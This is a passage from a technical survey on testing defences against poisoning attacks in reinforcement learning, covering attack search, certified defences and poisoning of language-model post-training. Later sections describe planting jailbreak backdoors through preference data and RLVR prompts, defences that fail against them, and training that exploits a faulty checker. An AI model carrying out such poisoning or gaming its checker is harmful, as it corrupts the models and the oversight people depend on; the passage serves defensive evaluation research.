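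The study also suggests that AutoAttack's success may not carry over to other fields. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple algorithms that need little compute break image defences more reliably than any human can, but expert humans still regularly outperform automated attacks on language models. A fixed ensemble works well only where someone has found reliably strong algorithms.

### The two-level problem

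In a test-time attack the agent has finished learning, so the attacker can try a disturbance, watch the result and try another. In a poisoning attack, each candidate poison needs an agent trained on it. The attacker's problem is to

minimise J(π_p) over all poisons p within the budget,

where π_p is the policy that the defended learner reaches when it trains on data corrupted by p, and J is the true return of that policy. This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem, because every step of the attacker's search contains a complete learning problem. The defence belongs to the inner problem, so an attacker who leaves it out is solving the problem for a different learner.

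If the delivery robot takes two hours to train, comparing 1,000 poisons takes 2,000 hours, or 10,000 hours with five random seeds for each. AT-DPT avoids most of this training time because its network's weights stay fixed during use, so its inner problem is only a short run of choices.

A common simplification is to assume that the learner ends up with a nearly optimal policy for the corrupted environment, whatever method it uses. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption for an attacker who controls a second agent in the victim's environment. The attacker changes that agent's behaviour as little as possible while ensuring that every nearly optimal response by the victim follows the attacker's chosen policy. Even with this simplification, deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard, so no known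 method can do it efficiently in every case.

For larger problems, Mohammadi and colleagues train the attacker and a stand-in for the victim in turns, giving the stand-in five times as many episodes. They then test each attacker on new victims that start learning from scratch, with five attackers per condition and five victims per attacker. A test of a poisoning defence needs new victims because a poison that works only on the agent the attacker trained with may succeed because of that agent's random seed.

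### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

Zhang and colleagues make the problem tractable by letting the attacker watch the learner and adjust the false rewards during training. Their learner uses Q-learning, and the attacker can see its whole table of expected returns. Because the attacker can steer the learner at every step, it doesn't have to predict the outcome of a complete training run.

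Zhang and colleagues' simplest environment is a chain of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants the agent to keep moving left, even when it is at the left-hand end and bumps into the wall. Zhang and colleagues count the steps, out of 100,000, on which the learner's table disagrees with the attacker's chosen policy. The count was about 9,430 for a hand-built attack that ignored the table and about 30 for one that used it.

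The comparison is not quite fair, because the first attack could change each reward by only 0.2 and the second by 1. But the extra budget probably explains only part of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks that ignored the table, a larger budget improved them only slightly. With a budget of 0.1, access to the table brought no advantage, so a designer who compared the two kinds of attack only at that budget would wrongly conclude that history-dependent attacks add nothing to a test.

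The attacker can also treat the attack as a decision process and solve it by reinforcement learning. At each step, the attacker's state consists of the learner's table and its latest experience, and the attacker's action is the change to the reward. The attacker's penalty grows with the distance between the learner's table and one that would produce the chosen policy. Zhang and colleagues used TD3, a standard learning algorithm, to improve on the hand-built attack in this way. On the five-position chain with a budget of 1, the number of steps fell from about 30 to 13. On a 10 × 10 grid, it fell from about 1,000 to 500 for one of the two policies they tried to force.

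Designers testing their own defence can read the learner's table at every step, though few real attackers could. The larger obstacle is scale, because the attacker's state has to include whatever the learner has learned. That is a small table in these experiments, but it could be millions of weights in a neural network.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the learner

Black-box attacks avoid the inner problem by not modelling the learner in detail. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that its black-box attack, U2, performs nearly as well as the best white-box attack known at the time, even though U2 starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm.

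Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to neural networks. They assume only that the learner will find a good policy for whatever rewards it receives. The attacker therefore needs false rewards that make a bad policy look best. In the game MountainCar, a car has to climb out of a valley and loses a point at every step, up to 200. A good policy scores about −100. One attack made good driving look unrewarding by corrupting the rewards at 4% of 80,000 steps, by at most 2.5 points each. The best policy the agent found during training then scored −200, the worst possible score.

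The attacker in that case had some prior knowledge, because it had first trained its own agent in the same environment for as many steps as the victim. Without this training, the attack was usually weaker, and against one learner in the game LunarLander it did no better than the baselines. Designers of defences can easily do the training, so they have little reason to test with the weaker version.

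*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) keeps the two-level form, but its inner problem contains the equation that expected returns must satisfy for the attacker's policy to look best, rather than the learner's training. The attacker falsifies both rewards and transitions, and estimates the unknown probabilities from data as they arrive. In five runs on a small maze, the learner came to prefer moving down at a crucial junction where it should have moved right, by the margin of 1.0 that the attacker had set. The test was easy because the environment supplied an example of every action in every position at each round, so the learner never had to explore.

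None of these black-box attacks is defence-aware. The learners in the experiments by Xu, Zeng and Singh and by Li and colleagues had no defence, and the attackers' calculations would not account for a reward filter or a trimmed average. The attacks need few resources and are strong enough to include in any suite, but against a new defence they have the same weakness as other stock attacks.

### Agents hardened against one adversary

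An agent hardened against one strong attack can still be vulnerable to a new one, as test-time attacks on game-playing agents show. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to play against agents that had already been trained, in games between simulated robots. As Mohammadi and colleagues explain, the attacker controls only the opponent. Some of these adversaries won by flailing on the ground, which confused the victim without obstructing it. Further training taught the victims to beat a particular adversary, but a newly trained adversary could beat them again.

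Go programs show the same pattern. KataGo plays better than the best humans, yet researchers trained an adversary that regularly beat it by drawing it into a ring-shaped formation it misjudges. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring formation.

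These results are good evidence that a defence's success against the attacker used to harden it is a poor predictor of its success against others. In the AT-DPT results, too, the version trained on fixed attackers did badly against history-dependent ones. Part of the reason may be that the training attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that when designers combined their image defences with adversarial training, many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. They warn that training against an attack that often fails will not produce resistance to stronger ones.

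The KataGo results can't show how easily a poisoning attacker would find a new attack. A Go adversary can play repeatedly against a program that never changes, whereas a poisoning attacker targets a program that is still learning, and may have only one training run in which to do it. Finding a new poison could therefore be much harder than finding a new way to beat KataGo. The weaknesses in KataGo also differ in kind from those created by poisoning, because the program learned them from clean data.

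### When a learned attack misses a weakness

A learned attack can fail because the defence is good or because the search for an attack was poor. The search was poor when Zhang and colleagues had TD3 find an attack from scratch. TD3 did not force all of the chosen actions in any of four experiments, although the learner had no defence and the hand-built attack succeeded. The researchers suspect that TD3 found only the positions that the learner visited often. In the same experiments, the designers of a useless defence might have credited it with stopping the attack.

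In this case, comparison with an older attack revealed the failure. Designers with a defence-aware attack should therefore still run the standard attacks under the same budget, because a new attack that does less damage than an old one is not the strongest available. Starting from the old attack, as Zhang and colleagues did, may be the quickest way to improve the new one.

Varying the attacker's budget is another way to check the attack. An attacker with a larger budget can leave part of it unused, so the damage should never fall as the budget rises. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting success against the budget and treats any fall as a likely flaw in the attack. Poisoning results vary between training runs, so the plot needs several seeds for each budget.

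An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed outright. For rewards, Zhang and colleagues show how large "unlimited" has to be. An attacker who may change every reward can force its chosen policy on an undefended Q-learner if the limit on each change exceeds

Δ₃ = (1 + γ) / 2 × (the largest amount by which another action beats the chosen one).

With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 2, Δ₃ is 1.9. A limit of 2 is above that, so if an attack with this limit still fails on the undefended learner, the fault lies with the attack. Attacks can also succeed with limits below Δ₃, as they did on the five-position chain, where the limit was 0.1 and Δ₃ was 0.132.

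One of the attacks by Xu, Zeng and Singh fails this check. In CartPole, an agent earns a point for every step it keeps a pole upright, up to 500. The attack adds a bonus whenever the agent does what a randomly chosen policy would do. Suppose the random policy drops the pole after 20 steps. With a bonus of b per step, it earns 20 + 20b. A skilled agent that agrees with it half the time earns 500 + 250b, which is higher for every positive b. The attack had no effect in CartPole, however large the bonus. Another attack in the same study, which penalised departures from a random policy, left the agent with a very low score.

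Sometimes no attack can succeed, and failure is the correct result. Suppose the delivery robot and a partner each choose one of two streets. The robot earns 1 if they choose the same street, 0 if they don't, and 0.3 if it waits. An attacker who controls the partner wants the robot to wait. Whatever the partner does, at least one street will match its choice at least half of the time. Choosing that street earns the robot an average of at least 0.5, so waiting is never the best choice. An attacker who could falsify rewards would only have to raise the reward for waiting above 1. Mohammadi and colleagues use a similar example to show that a policy may be easy to force through rewards but impossible to force through another agent. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines when reward attacks are feasible in linear environments, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features.

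A learned attack should also do more damage than random corruption. If it doesn't, that is strong evidence that the attack is broken, but passing this test is only weak evidence that the attack is good, because random corruption can be almost harmless. In the game Acrobot, a good policy finishes in about 100 steps and scores about −100, while the worst takes 500 steps and scores −500. Adding a bonus of b to a random 2% of steps raises these scores by 2b and 10b on average, so the worst policy looks better only if b is greater than 50. Xu, Zeng and Singh capped each change at 4, which made their random attack almost harmless. The direction of the change also matters. A random penalty in Acrobot makes long, bad episodes look even worse, and the agent still learned an optimal policy.

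The most direct way to check an attack is to plant a weakness that it should exploit. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) mentions earlier work on passive indicators, values that hint at a failed test, but with a planted weakness the designers know in advance that the attack should succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests building deliberately insecure models and confirming that a new attack breaks them. For a poisoning defence, the designers could leave the reward filter in place but set its threshold so high that it removes nothing. The attack should then do as much harm as it does to an undefended agent. If it does less, some other part of the system is obstructing the attack, and its failure against the working filter is no evidence that the filter protects the agent.

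## Can a mathematical guarantee replace testing?

Testing with even a carefully checked attack can miss a weakness, because no search covers every possible poison. A certificate's proof depends only on how much of the data an attacker may change, so it needs no search and also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A test gives an upper bound on robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound:

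certified return ≤ min J(a) over A ≤ min J(a) over S,

where A is again the set of all attacks within the threat model and S is the suite. If the designers of the delivery robot certify a return of 40 and their most damaging attack reduces it to 70, the true worst case lies between 40 and 70. A stronger attack may lower the 70, and a better proof may raise the 40.

### Certifying by vote

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, present what they describe as the first framework for certifying offline reinforcement learning against poisoning. Suppose the delivery company has a log of 5,000 journeys. A fixed rule assigns each journey to one of 50 parts using only that journey's data, so a false journey can't move other journeys to different parts. For Atari games, Wu and colleagues add up all the pixel values in a trajectory and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. The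 company trains a separate policy on each part, and the 50 policies vote at every junction. The action with the most votes wins, and a fixed order of actions settles ties.

Adding or deleting one journey changes one part, and so at most one policy. At worst, that policy switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by 2. The number of changes that cannot alter the action is therefore

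K = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down,

if ties go to the winner. If they go to the runner-up, the margin is one vote smaller.

Suppose 30 policies vote to turn left, 14 to go straight on and 6 to turn right, and left wins any tie. Then K is 8, because if eight policies switch from left to straight on, the vote is tied at 22 and the robot still turns left, but a ninth switch would make it go straight on by 23 votes to 21. Replacing a true journey with a false one counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so the certificate covers four replacements, whatever the false journeys contain.

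The company may not have a clean log, but the proof also holds when starting from the suspect one. If the suspect log gives K = 8 and the clean log differs from it by at most eight changes, the clean log would have produced the same action. That action may still be a bad one, since fifty policies that always turned left would get the highest possible certificate even where turning left was wrong.

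Some states have narrow margins, and Wu and colleagues try to widen them by counting votes from several recent states together. In their example, six policies split three to three at the current state, so K is 0. Over the last seven states the vote is 36 to 6, and each corrupted policy can switch at most seven votes, so K rises to 2. This works in Freeway, where the player mostly walks forward. In Breakout, where the right action changes quickly, the agent performed much worse. Its average return without poisoning was 97.6 with ordinary training, 60.3 with simple voting and 15.0 with votes counted over four states, although returns varied widely between episodes.

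COPA can also certify a return. It calculates which actions each budget makes possible and follows all of them. With votes of 30, 14 and 6, nine changes could make the robot go straight on, and thirteen could make it turn right. Each possible action starts a new branch with its own votes at the next junction, and the lowest return on any branch is the certified return. The method requires a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The number of branches also grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

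With 50 parts, K cannot exceed 25, however long the log is. The highest threshold in Freeway was about 0.02% of 121,892 trajectories, or roughly 24. More parts would raise this limit but leave each policy with less data.

### Certifying through noisy training

A later method borrows from differential privacy, a technique that stops a trained model from revealing individual records. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit how far any one record can shift the network's weights during training and then add random noise. As a result, changing a few records can only slightly change the probability of any training outcome. In the simpler version of their proof,

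certified return = e^(−κ) × (J − bδ),

where J is the expected return without poisoning, b is the highest possible return and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. The quantity κ grows with the number of poisoned records and shrinks as the noise increases. With J = 80, b = 100 and δ = 0.001, the certified return is 48.5 when κ is 0.5 and 29.4 when κ is 1.

COPA's return certificate covers a single episode in a deterministic environment. The newer certificate covers the average return in an environment with randomness. It also allows continuous actions, such as steering angles, and has a separate version for attackers who alter single steps instead of whole trajectories. But its guarantee is statistical. It relies on estimates with a stated confidence level (99.9% in the experiments), and a single trained agent can fall below the certified average.

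Liu and colleagues report that in Freeway they can certify at least half the return with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The first percentage is about 900 times the second, but they refer to datasets of different sizes. Liu and colleagues' Freeway log has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so COPA's percentage must refer to its original log of 121,892. In absolute numbers, Liu and colleagues certify against about 70 poisoned trajectories and COPA against about 10. The two methods also count changes differently, because replacing a trajectory is one change for Liu and colleagues and two for COPA. COPA's certificate covers only the first 400 steps.

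Certificates for single actions allow a closer comparison, because Liu and colleagues ran COPA in the same setting and chose noise levels that gave similar returns without poisoning. With DQN, a standard learner, their method guaranteed that an action would not change under an average of 58.7 poisoned trajectories in Freeway, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6. The "5 times" improvement in their abstract refers to the largest certified budget at any step, so it is a poor guide to the improvement at a typical step in Breakout.

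The size of a certificate depends on the proof as well as the defence. Liu and colleagues calculated their certificates with two versions of differential privacy. For the same learner, game and noise level, one gave the 58.7 above and the other gave 0.7. A low certificate may therefore reflect a weak proof, and is not evidence that an attack exists.

Liu and colleagues also ran two reward attacks on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. The defended agent's return without poisoning was 87.0.

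| Trajectories poisoned | Certified average return | Return with rewards reversed | Return with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 68.5 | 79.7 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 61.0 | 75.9 |

At 20%, the true worst case is somewhere between 23.2 and 61.0. Liu and colleagues point out that the agent did much better than its certificate, as expected of a worst-case bound. But neither attack took the defence into account, so the gap could come from a loose bound, weak attacks or both. A defence-aware attack would help narrow the gap.

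### Guarantees against an assumed attacker

Some guarantees depend on assumptions about how the attacker behaves instead of a limit on how much it can change. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) lets the attacker change every reward by any amount, but assumes that it makes the smallest total change needed for a particular policy to beat all others by a fixed margin. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the rewards.

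Suppose the delivery robot's river route is truly worth 5, the main road 8 and the hill road 1. The attacker wants the river route to look better than any other by 1. The smallest change that achieves this adds 2 to the river route and subtracts 2 from the main road, so the routes appear to be worth 7, 6 and 1. Without a defence, the robot takes the river route and earns 5.

The defence works backwards from the attacker's thrift. The main road is exactly 1 behind, so the attacker may have pushed it down. The hill road is further behind, so a thrifty attacker would have left it alone. The true values must then be 7 − x for the river route and 6 + x for the main road, where x is unknown but not negative. The policy with the best worst case takes each route half the time and earns

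(7 − x + 6 + x) / 2 = 6.5,

whatever x is. In larger environments, the defence solves a similar problem with linear constraints, and the agent's true return is always at least as high as its return under the false rewards.

The defender also needs an upper limit on the attacker's lead. Suppose it assumes a lead of at most 2, but the attacker chooses 3, so the robot sees 8 for the river route and 5 for the main road. That gap is larger than the defender expects from an attack, so the robot takes the river route. Banihashem and colleagues prove that whenever the defender underestimates the lead, the defended agent adopts the attacker's policy. Setting the limit too high can reduce the agent's reward when nobody has attacked. If the values really were 8 and 5, a defender prepared for a lead of 3 would still split its journeys and earn 6.5 instead of 8.

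An attacker willing to make larger changes can make the defence harmful. In the same example, it could show the robot rewards of 7 for the river route, 4 for the main road and 6 for the hill road. The hill road then appears exactly 1 worse than the river route, so the defence splits the journeys between them. It calculates a guaranteed return of 6.5, but the robot earns (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, less than the 5 it would have earned without a defence. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change. Designers could easily miss the problem if they tested only with the attack that the theorem assumes.

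Random noise can also hide the pattern. When Banihashem and colleagues added noise to the rewards after the attack, the defence helped less because the agent could no longer identify all the policies exactly one lead behind. A wider tolerance helped, but it can also include policies that the attacker never touched. Banihashem and colleagues leave attackers with a different structure to future work.

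*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) drops the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's setting in advance. In each round of a repeated interaction, the attacker chooses a setting, such as the lead, and poisons the rewards. The defender chooses its own setting, computes a policy from the poisoned rewards and then learns the policy's true return. The attacker can base its choices on earlier rounds, has no budget limit and sees the defender's strategy after every round.

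The defender uses Exp3, a standard method that gradually favours the settings that have worked well. Its regret, meaning its total shortfall against the best single setting in hindsight, is at most of order √(T × D × ln D) for D possible settings and T rounds. With five settings, and ignoring a constant factor, this bound is about 28 after 100 rounds and 284 after 10,000. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls from 0.28 to 0.03, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. Nika and colleagues also prove that no defender can improve on the √T growth when the true rewards may change arbitrarily between rounds.

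But regret only compares settings of the same defence. If all five settings earn 0.2 against an unexpected attack, the regret is zero but the robot still performs badly. The defence also needs the attack model as an input. Nika and colleagues show that defences which ignore the attack's structure and the false rewards can have regret that grows in proportion to T. The defender also needs the true return after each round, so the delivery company would need a parcel count that the attacker cannot alter.

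### Losses that no defence can avoid

Theory also limits what any certificate could guarantee. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study linear environments with d known features where an attacker can corrupt a fraction ε of the log. They prove that a loss of order d × ε is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the attacker changes only the rewards.

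The number of features matters because an attacker can concentrate false records on one of them. Suppose a town has ten separate routes, each making up a tenth of the log, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who may falsify 1% of the log can corrupt 10% of one route's records and shift that route's average by 0.1. The robot then cannot distinguish a route worth 0.6 from one worth 0.5 with false records. A longer log doesn't help if the attacker still controls 1% of it. With 100 equally common routes, the same 1% could replace every record of one route.

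Zhang, Chen and colleagues also show that when the log covers some actions poorly, the learner must know ε. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 logged journeys use the main road and earn 0.6 on average, while 20 use a tunnel and earn 0.9. If the log is clean, the robot should take the tunnel. If 2% of the records may be false, the attacker could have invented all 20 tunnel journeys, so the main road is safer. The log is identical in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from it which road to choose. Their robust learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from its predictions, and the size of that allowance depends on ε. A test that gives the learner the correct ε therefore gives it information that a real operator may not have.

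### Environments that resist poisoning

The lower bound describes the worst environment, and many environments are harder to poison. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a condition that separates vulnerable linear environments from the rest. A linear environment is vulnerable if an attacker can force a chosen policy with a total amount of poisoning that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

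If the robot has two routes and learns about each separately, an attacker who wants it to take the river route can lower the reward whenever it takes the main road. The robot soon stops taking the main road, so the attacker has few rewards left to change.

A shared feature can block this attack. Suppose the robot predicts rewards only from the number of parcels on a route. The river route has one parcel, the main road has two, and each parcel is truly worth 1. To prefer the river route, the robot must believe that parcels have negative value. It would then expect a loss on the river route, where it actually earns 1, so the attacker would have to falsify that reward on every journey, and the total falsification would never stop growing.

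Suppose the robot also records whether a route has a toll bridge, and only the main road has one. The attacker can make the bridge appear to reduce a route's reward by 2. The river route is still worth 1, but the main road now appears to be worth 0, so the attack again takes little effort. For these routes, that depends on whether some set of false weights leaves the chosen route's reward unchanged and makes every alternative worse.

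In the town without the toll feature, a robot with no defence resists every low-budget attack that tries to force it onto the river route. A useless defence would therefore get a perfect score there, much as it would against TrojDRL in Highway Merge. Designers can switch to a stronger attack, Q-Incept, in Highway Merge, but no stronger low-budget attack exists in this town, so they have to test in another environment.

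How much poisoning a certificate covers also depends partly on the environment. At the same noise level, Liu and colleagues' certificate for DQN's actions covered an average of 58.7 poisoned trajectories in Freeway but only 16.9 in Breakout, although the Breakout log had almost four times as many trajectories. Wu and colleagues also found Freeway the easiest of their three environments to certify.

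### Certified budgets and real attacks

A certificate is useful against a known attack only if it covers that attack's budget. The table compares the budgets that the two offline certificates cover with those used in attack experiments.

| Result | Unit | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| COPA, half the return certified in Freeway | Trajectories | 0.008% |
| Liu and colleagues, half the return certified in Freeway | Trajectories | 7.17% |
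| Liu and colleagues, largest certificate for an action in Freeway | Single steps | 0.01% |
| Q-Incept, about 90% backdoor success in Frogger | Single steps | 0.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, corrupted logs | Single records | 30% |
| Sasnauskas and colleagues, false rewards in the bandit | Single steps | 40% |

Poisoning rates measured in steps can't be compared directly with rates measured in trajectories. If an attacker corrupts a random 0.1% of steps and each trajectory has 2,000 steps, about 86% of trajectories will contain at least one false step, so a certificate for 7% of trajectories doesn't cover the attack. Both certificates also assume a fixed log, whereas Q-Incept and the bandit attacks target agents that learn as they act.

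These certificates don't cover some attacks at any budget. Wu and colleagues warn that theirs does not hold if the attacker modifies the training algorithm. Neither certificate covers InfrectroRL, because it alters the weights of a finished model and changes no training data. The certificates for returns assume a clean environment after training, so they don't limit the damage when a backdoor's trigger appears. COPA's certificate for actions can cover a triggered state, but only if the operator calculates the margin from the votes in that state.

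Testing is still useful within the certified budget because the software may not match the proof. COPA's proof requires the 50 policies to learn independently. If an engineer saved time by training one shared image-processing network on the whole log, a single false journey could influence all 50 votes, and the calculated margin would no longer be guaranteed. An attack that changes a certified action within the stated budget proves that the software contains such an error.

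## How broadly are defences tested when language models are trained by reinforcement?

The defended agents so far have played games, controlled robots or chosen routes. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the last stages of training a language model, after it has learned to predict text. False data can enter this training in at least five places, but a typical test of a defence covers one.

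### Where the poison can enter

Suppose the delivery company uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train an assistant that answers customers' questions. People read two replies to the same question and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these labels to score replies, and the assistant then learns by reinforcement to write replies that score well. An attacker can flip the labels, add false comparisons or tamper with the reward model.

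Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels without a reward model or a reinforcement-learning step. For each pair of replies, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))]),

where π is the probability that the assistant gives a reply, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β controls how closely the assistant stays to the copy. Training therefore makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Flipping the label reverses the direction, so an attack on the labels works on DPO too.

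For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the examples of running tests on code and marking a multiple-choice question. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and each answer competes with the others:

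advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 3 of 12 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every word of a correct answer more likely and every word of a wrong one less likely.

GRPO uses no preference labels, so *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it as essentially robust to preference poisoning. An attacker can still poison the prompts or corrupt the checker. When several machines share their answers during training, the attacker can also submit poisoned answers, an exception the paper acknowledges.

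Most of the early attacks targeted preference data. RLHFPoison (2024) flipped labels so that a model wrote much longer answers when a trigger appeared. In the same year, Rando and Tramèr used tampered feedback to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, according to Guo, Shi and colleagues in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026). This backdoor makes a model obey harmful requests that contain a trigger word. Best-of-Venom (2024) injected poisoned comparisons. According to *SAFER* (2025), another attack planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning only 0.5% of the preference data. PoisonBench tested a wide range of models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and its effect, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). PoisonBench measures how vulnerable models are, rather than testing several attacks against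 several defences.

### Flipped labels

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. The attacker flips up to K labels of its choice in a fixed dataset before training. The defender sees only the resulting data and an upper limit on K.

The defence is designed for log-linear models, in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. In these models, flipping a pair's label shifts its training gradient by the same amount throughout training. The size of the shift depends on how much the two replies' features differ, not on which one is labelled better, so the defender can calculate it from poisoned data. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the largest potential shifts, whether or not anyone has flipped them. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Both have regularised versions, which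 penalise the model for moving away from its starting weights.

Yang, Xu and Lai prove that after trimming, no set of K or fewer flips can move the average gradient away from the clean one by more than

(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K),

where N is the number of pairs, S is the sum of the K largest shifts and δ is the next largest. The first term covers the clean information lost with the deleted pairs, and the second covers the flips that survive. If training stays within a bounded region, the result also limits how far the final model can end up from a cleanly trained one. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

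However, the theorem does not show that the defence helps. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller than the bound above. For example, if there are ten pairs and three flips, and the largest shifts are 2, 1.8, 1.6 and 1, the bound is 1.27 with trimming and 0.54 without. A tighter version of the theorem uses the actual loss from deleting pairs, but the defender would need the clean labels to calculate it. Yang, Xu and Lai acknowledge that their theorem does not rank defences.

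The evidence that trimming helps therefore has to come from experiments. The main one uses 160,000 comparisons of replies from Reddit and flips 30% of the labels in three ways. Random corruption picks pairs by chance, the top-impact attack picks those with the largest shifts, and the targeted attack, BMP-A, picks flips that together steer training towards a chosen wrong policy. The table shows the KL divergence of each trained model's choices from those of a cleanly trained DPO model, where 0 means identical.

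| Method | No attack | Random | Top-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (undefended) | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| NR-DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

NR-DPO, an older method that corrects for random flips at a known rate, is the best of the five under random corruption and the worst under the targeted attack. Trim-K does best against the top-impact attack, but this is the easiest possible test of that defence because the attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K deletes only 42% of the flipped pairs and does worse than no defence.

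WDPO has the best worst-case result in the table, but it is almost as far from the clean model without an attack as with one. An untrained model would also get the same score in every column. The study's distances between weights suggest that comparing defences with an untrained model matters. The targeted attack aims for the mirror image of the clean solution, with the starting weights halfway between the two. The starting weights are therefore about 20.2 from the clean solution, half the target's distance of 40.3. Regularised Trim-K ended up 21.2 from the clean solution under this attack, so by this measure the operator would have done slightly better not to train. Distance between weights is a cruder measure than KL divergence, but an untrained model would be a useful control and would take little compute.

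Yang, Xu and Lai call the 30% rate a severe stress test and do not present it as an estimate of real attacks. In a smaller experiment on three datasets, every regularised method did worse than undefended DPO when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels. The attack may have been weak at that rate, because the attacker was still aiming for the distant target and ended up far from it.

None of the three attacks takes the defence into account. An attacker who knew that Trim-K would delete the pairs with the largest shifts could use the whole budget on other pairs. The guarantee covers this attacker, but the experiments don't measure how much damage such an attack would do. Neither the guarantee nor the experiments cover attackers who add comparisons or rewrite replies, and no experiment tests a backdoor.

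*TPO* (2026), which proposes another robust form of DPO, also tests only label flips. It uses two attacks, random flips and flips chosen by margin, each at six rates from 10% to 40%. It measures preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model favours the better reply, but this may be a poor guide to what a model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with 10% poisoned pairs learned the attacker's preference in about 99% of those pairs, but that preference carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts.

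### Poisoned prompts and faulty checkers

Guo and colleagues attack RLVR through the prompts alone. They add 200 prompts, about 2% of the training data, in which the model must comply with a harmful request to earn the reward for a correct answer. The checker grades only the answer, so it rewards compliance without any change to its code. Across five models and three kinds of task, the trigger raised the rate of harmful responses from 9–25% to 60–76%. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as models trained on clean prompts.

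They then ran four existing defences on a small model and compared their backdoor with one planted by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example answers. RPO and Self-Reminder are general defences against jailbreaks, while CleanGen and CROW were designed for backdoors. The table shows attack success rates.

| Backdoor planted through | No defence | RPO | Self-Reminder | CleanGen | CROW |
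|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.8% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| RLVR | 68.9% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 57.0% | 61.0% |

The reductions are approximate because the undefended rates may cover a different set of requests from the defended ones. But CleanGen and CROW clearly worked against the fine-tuned backdoor and mostly failed against the one in the model trained by reinforcement. Poor setup is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, as it was when BIRD and SHINE stopped TrojDRL but not InfrectroRL. A designer who had tested only fine-tuned backdoors would have expected both CleanGen and CROW to protect a model trained by reinforcement.

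Guo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement changes the model's decisions, whereas fine-tuning creates shallower associations that a defence can remove. They also admit that their trigger is easier to detect than a single word because it is a long set of instructions. None of the four defences screens the training prompts for such instructions, though this is an obvious thing to try.

A faulty checker can do damage even without an attacker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a GRPO experiment in which the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened with all five random seeds. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) offers the explanation that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

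Several other studies have concluded that RLVR withstands noisy rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the supposedly noisy data in earlier work contained many correct labels. On data that really was wrong, two methods meant to stabilise training did no better than plain GRPO. Some proposed corrections for noisy rewards assume, as NR-DPO does, that errors are random and independent. NR-DPO failed badly when an attacker chose the errors.

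### Answers shared between machines

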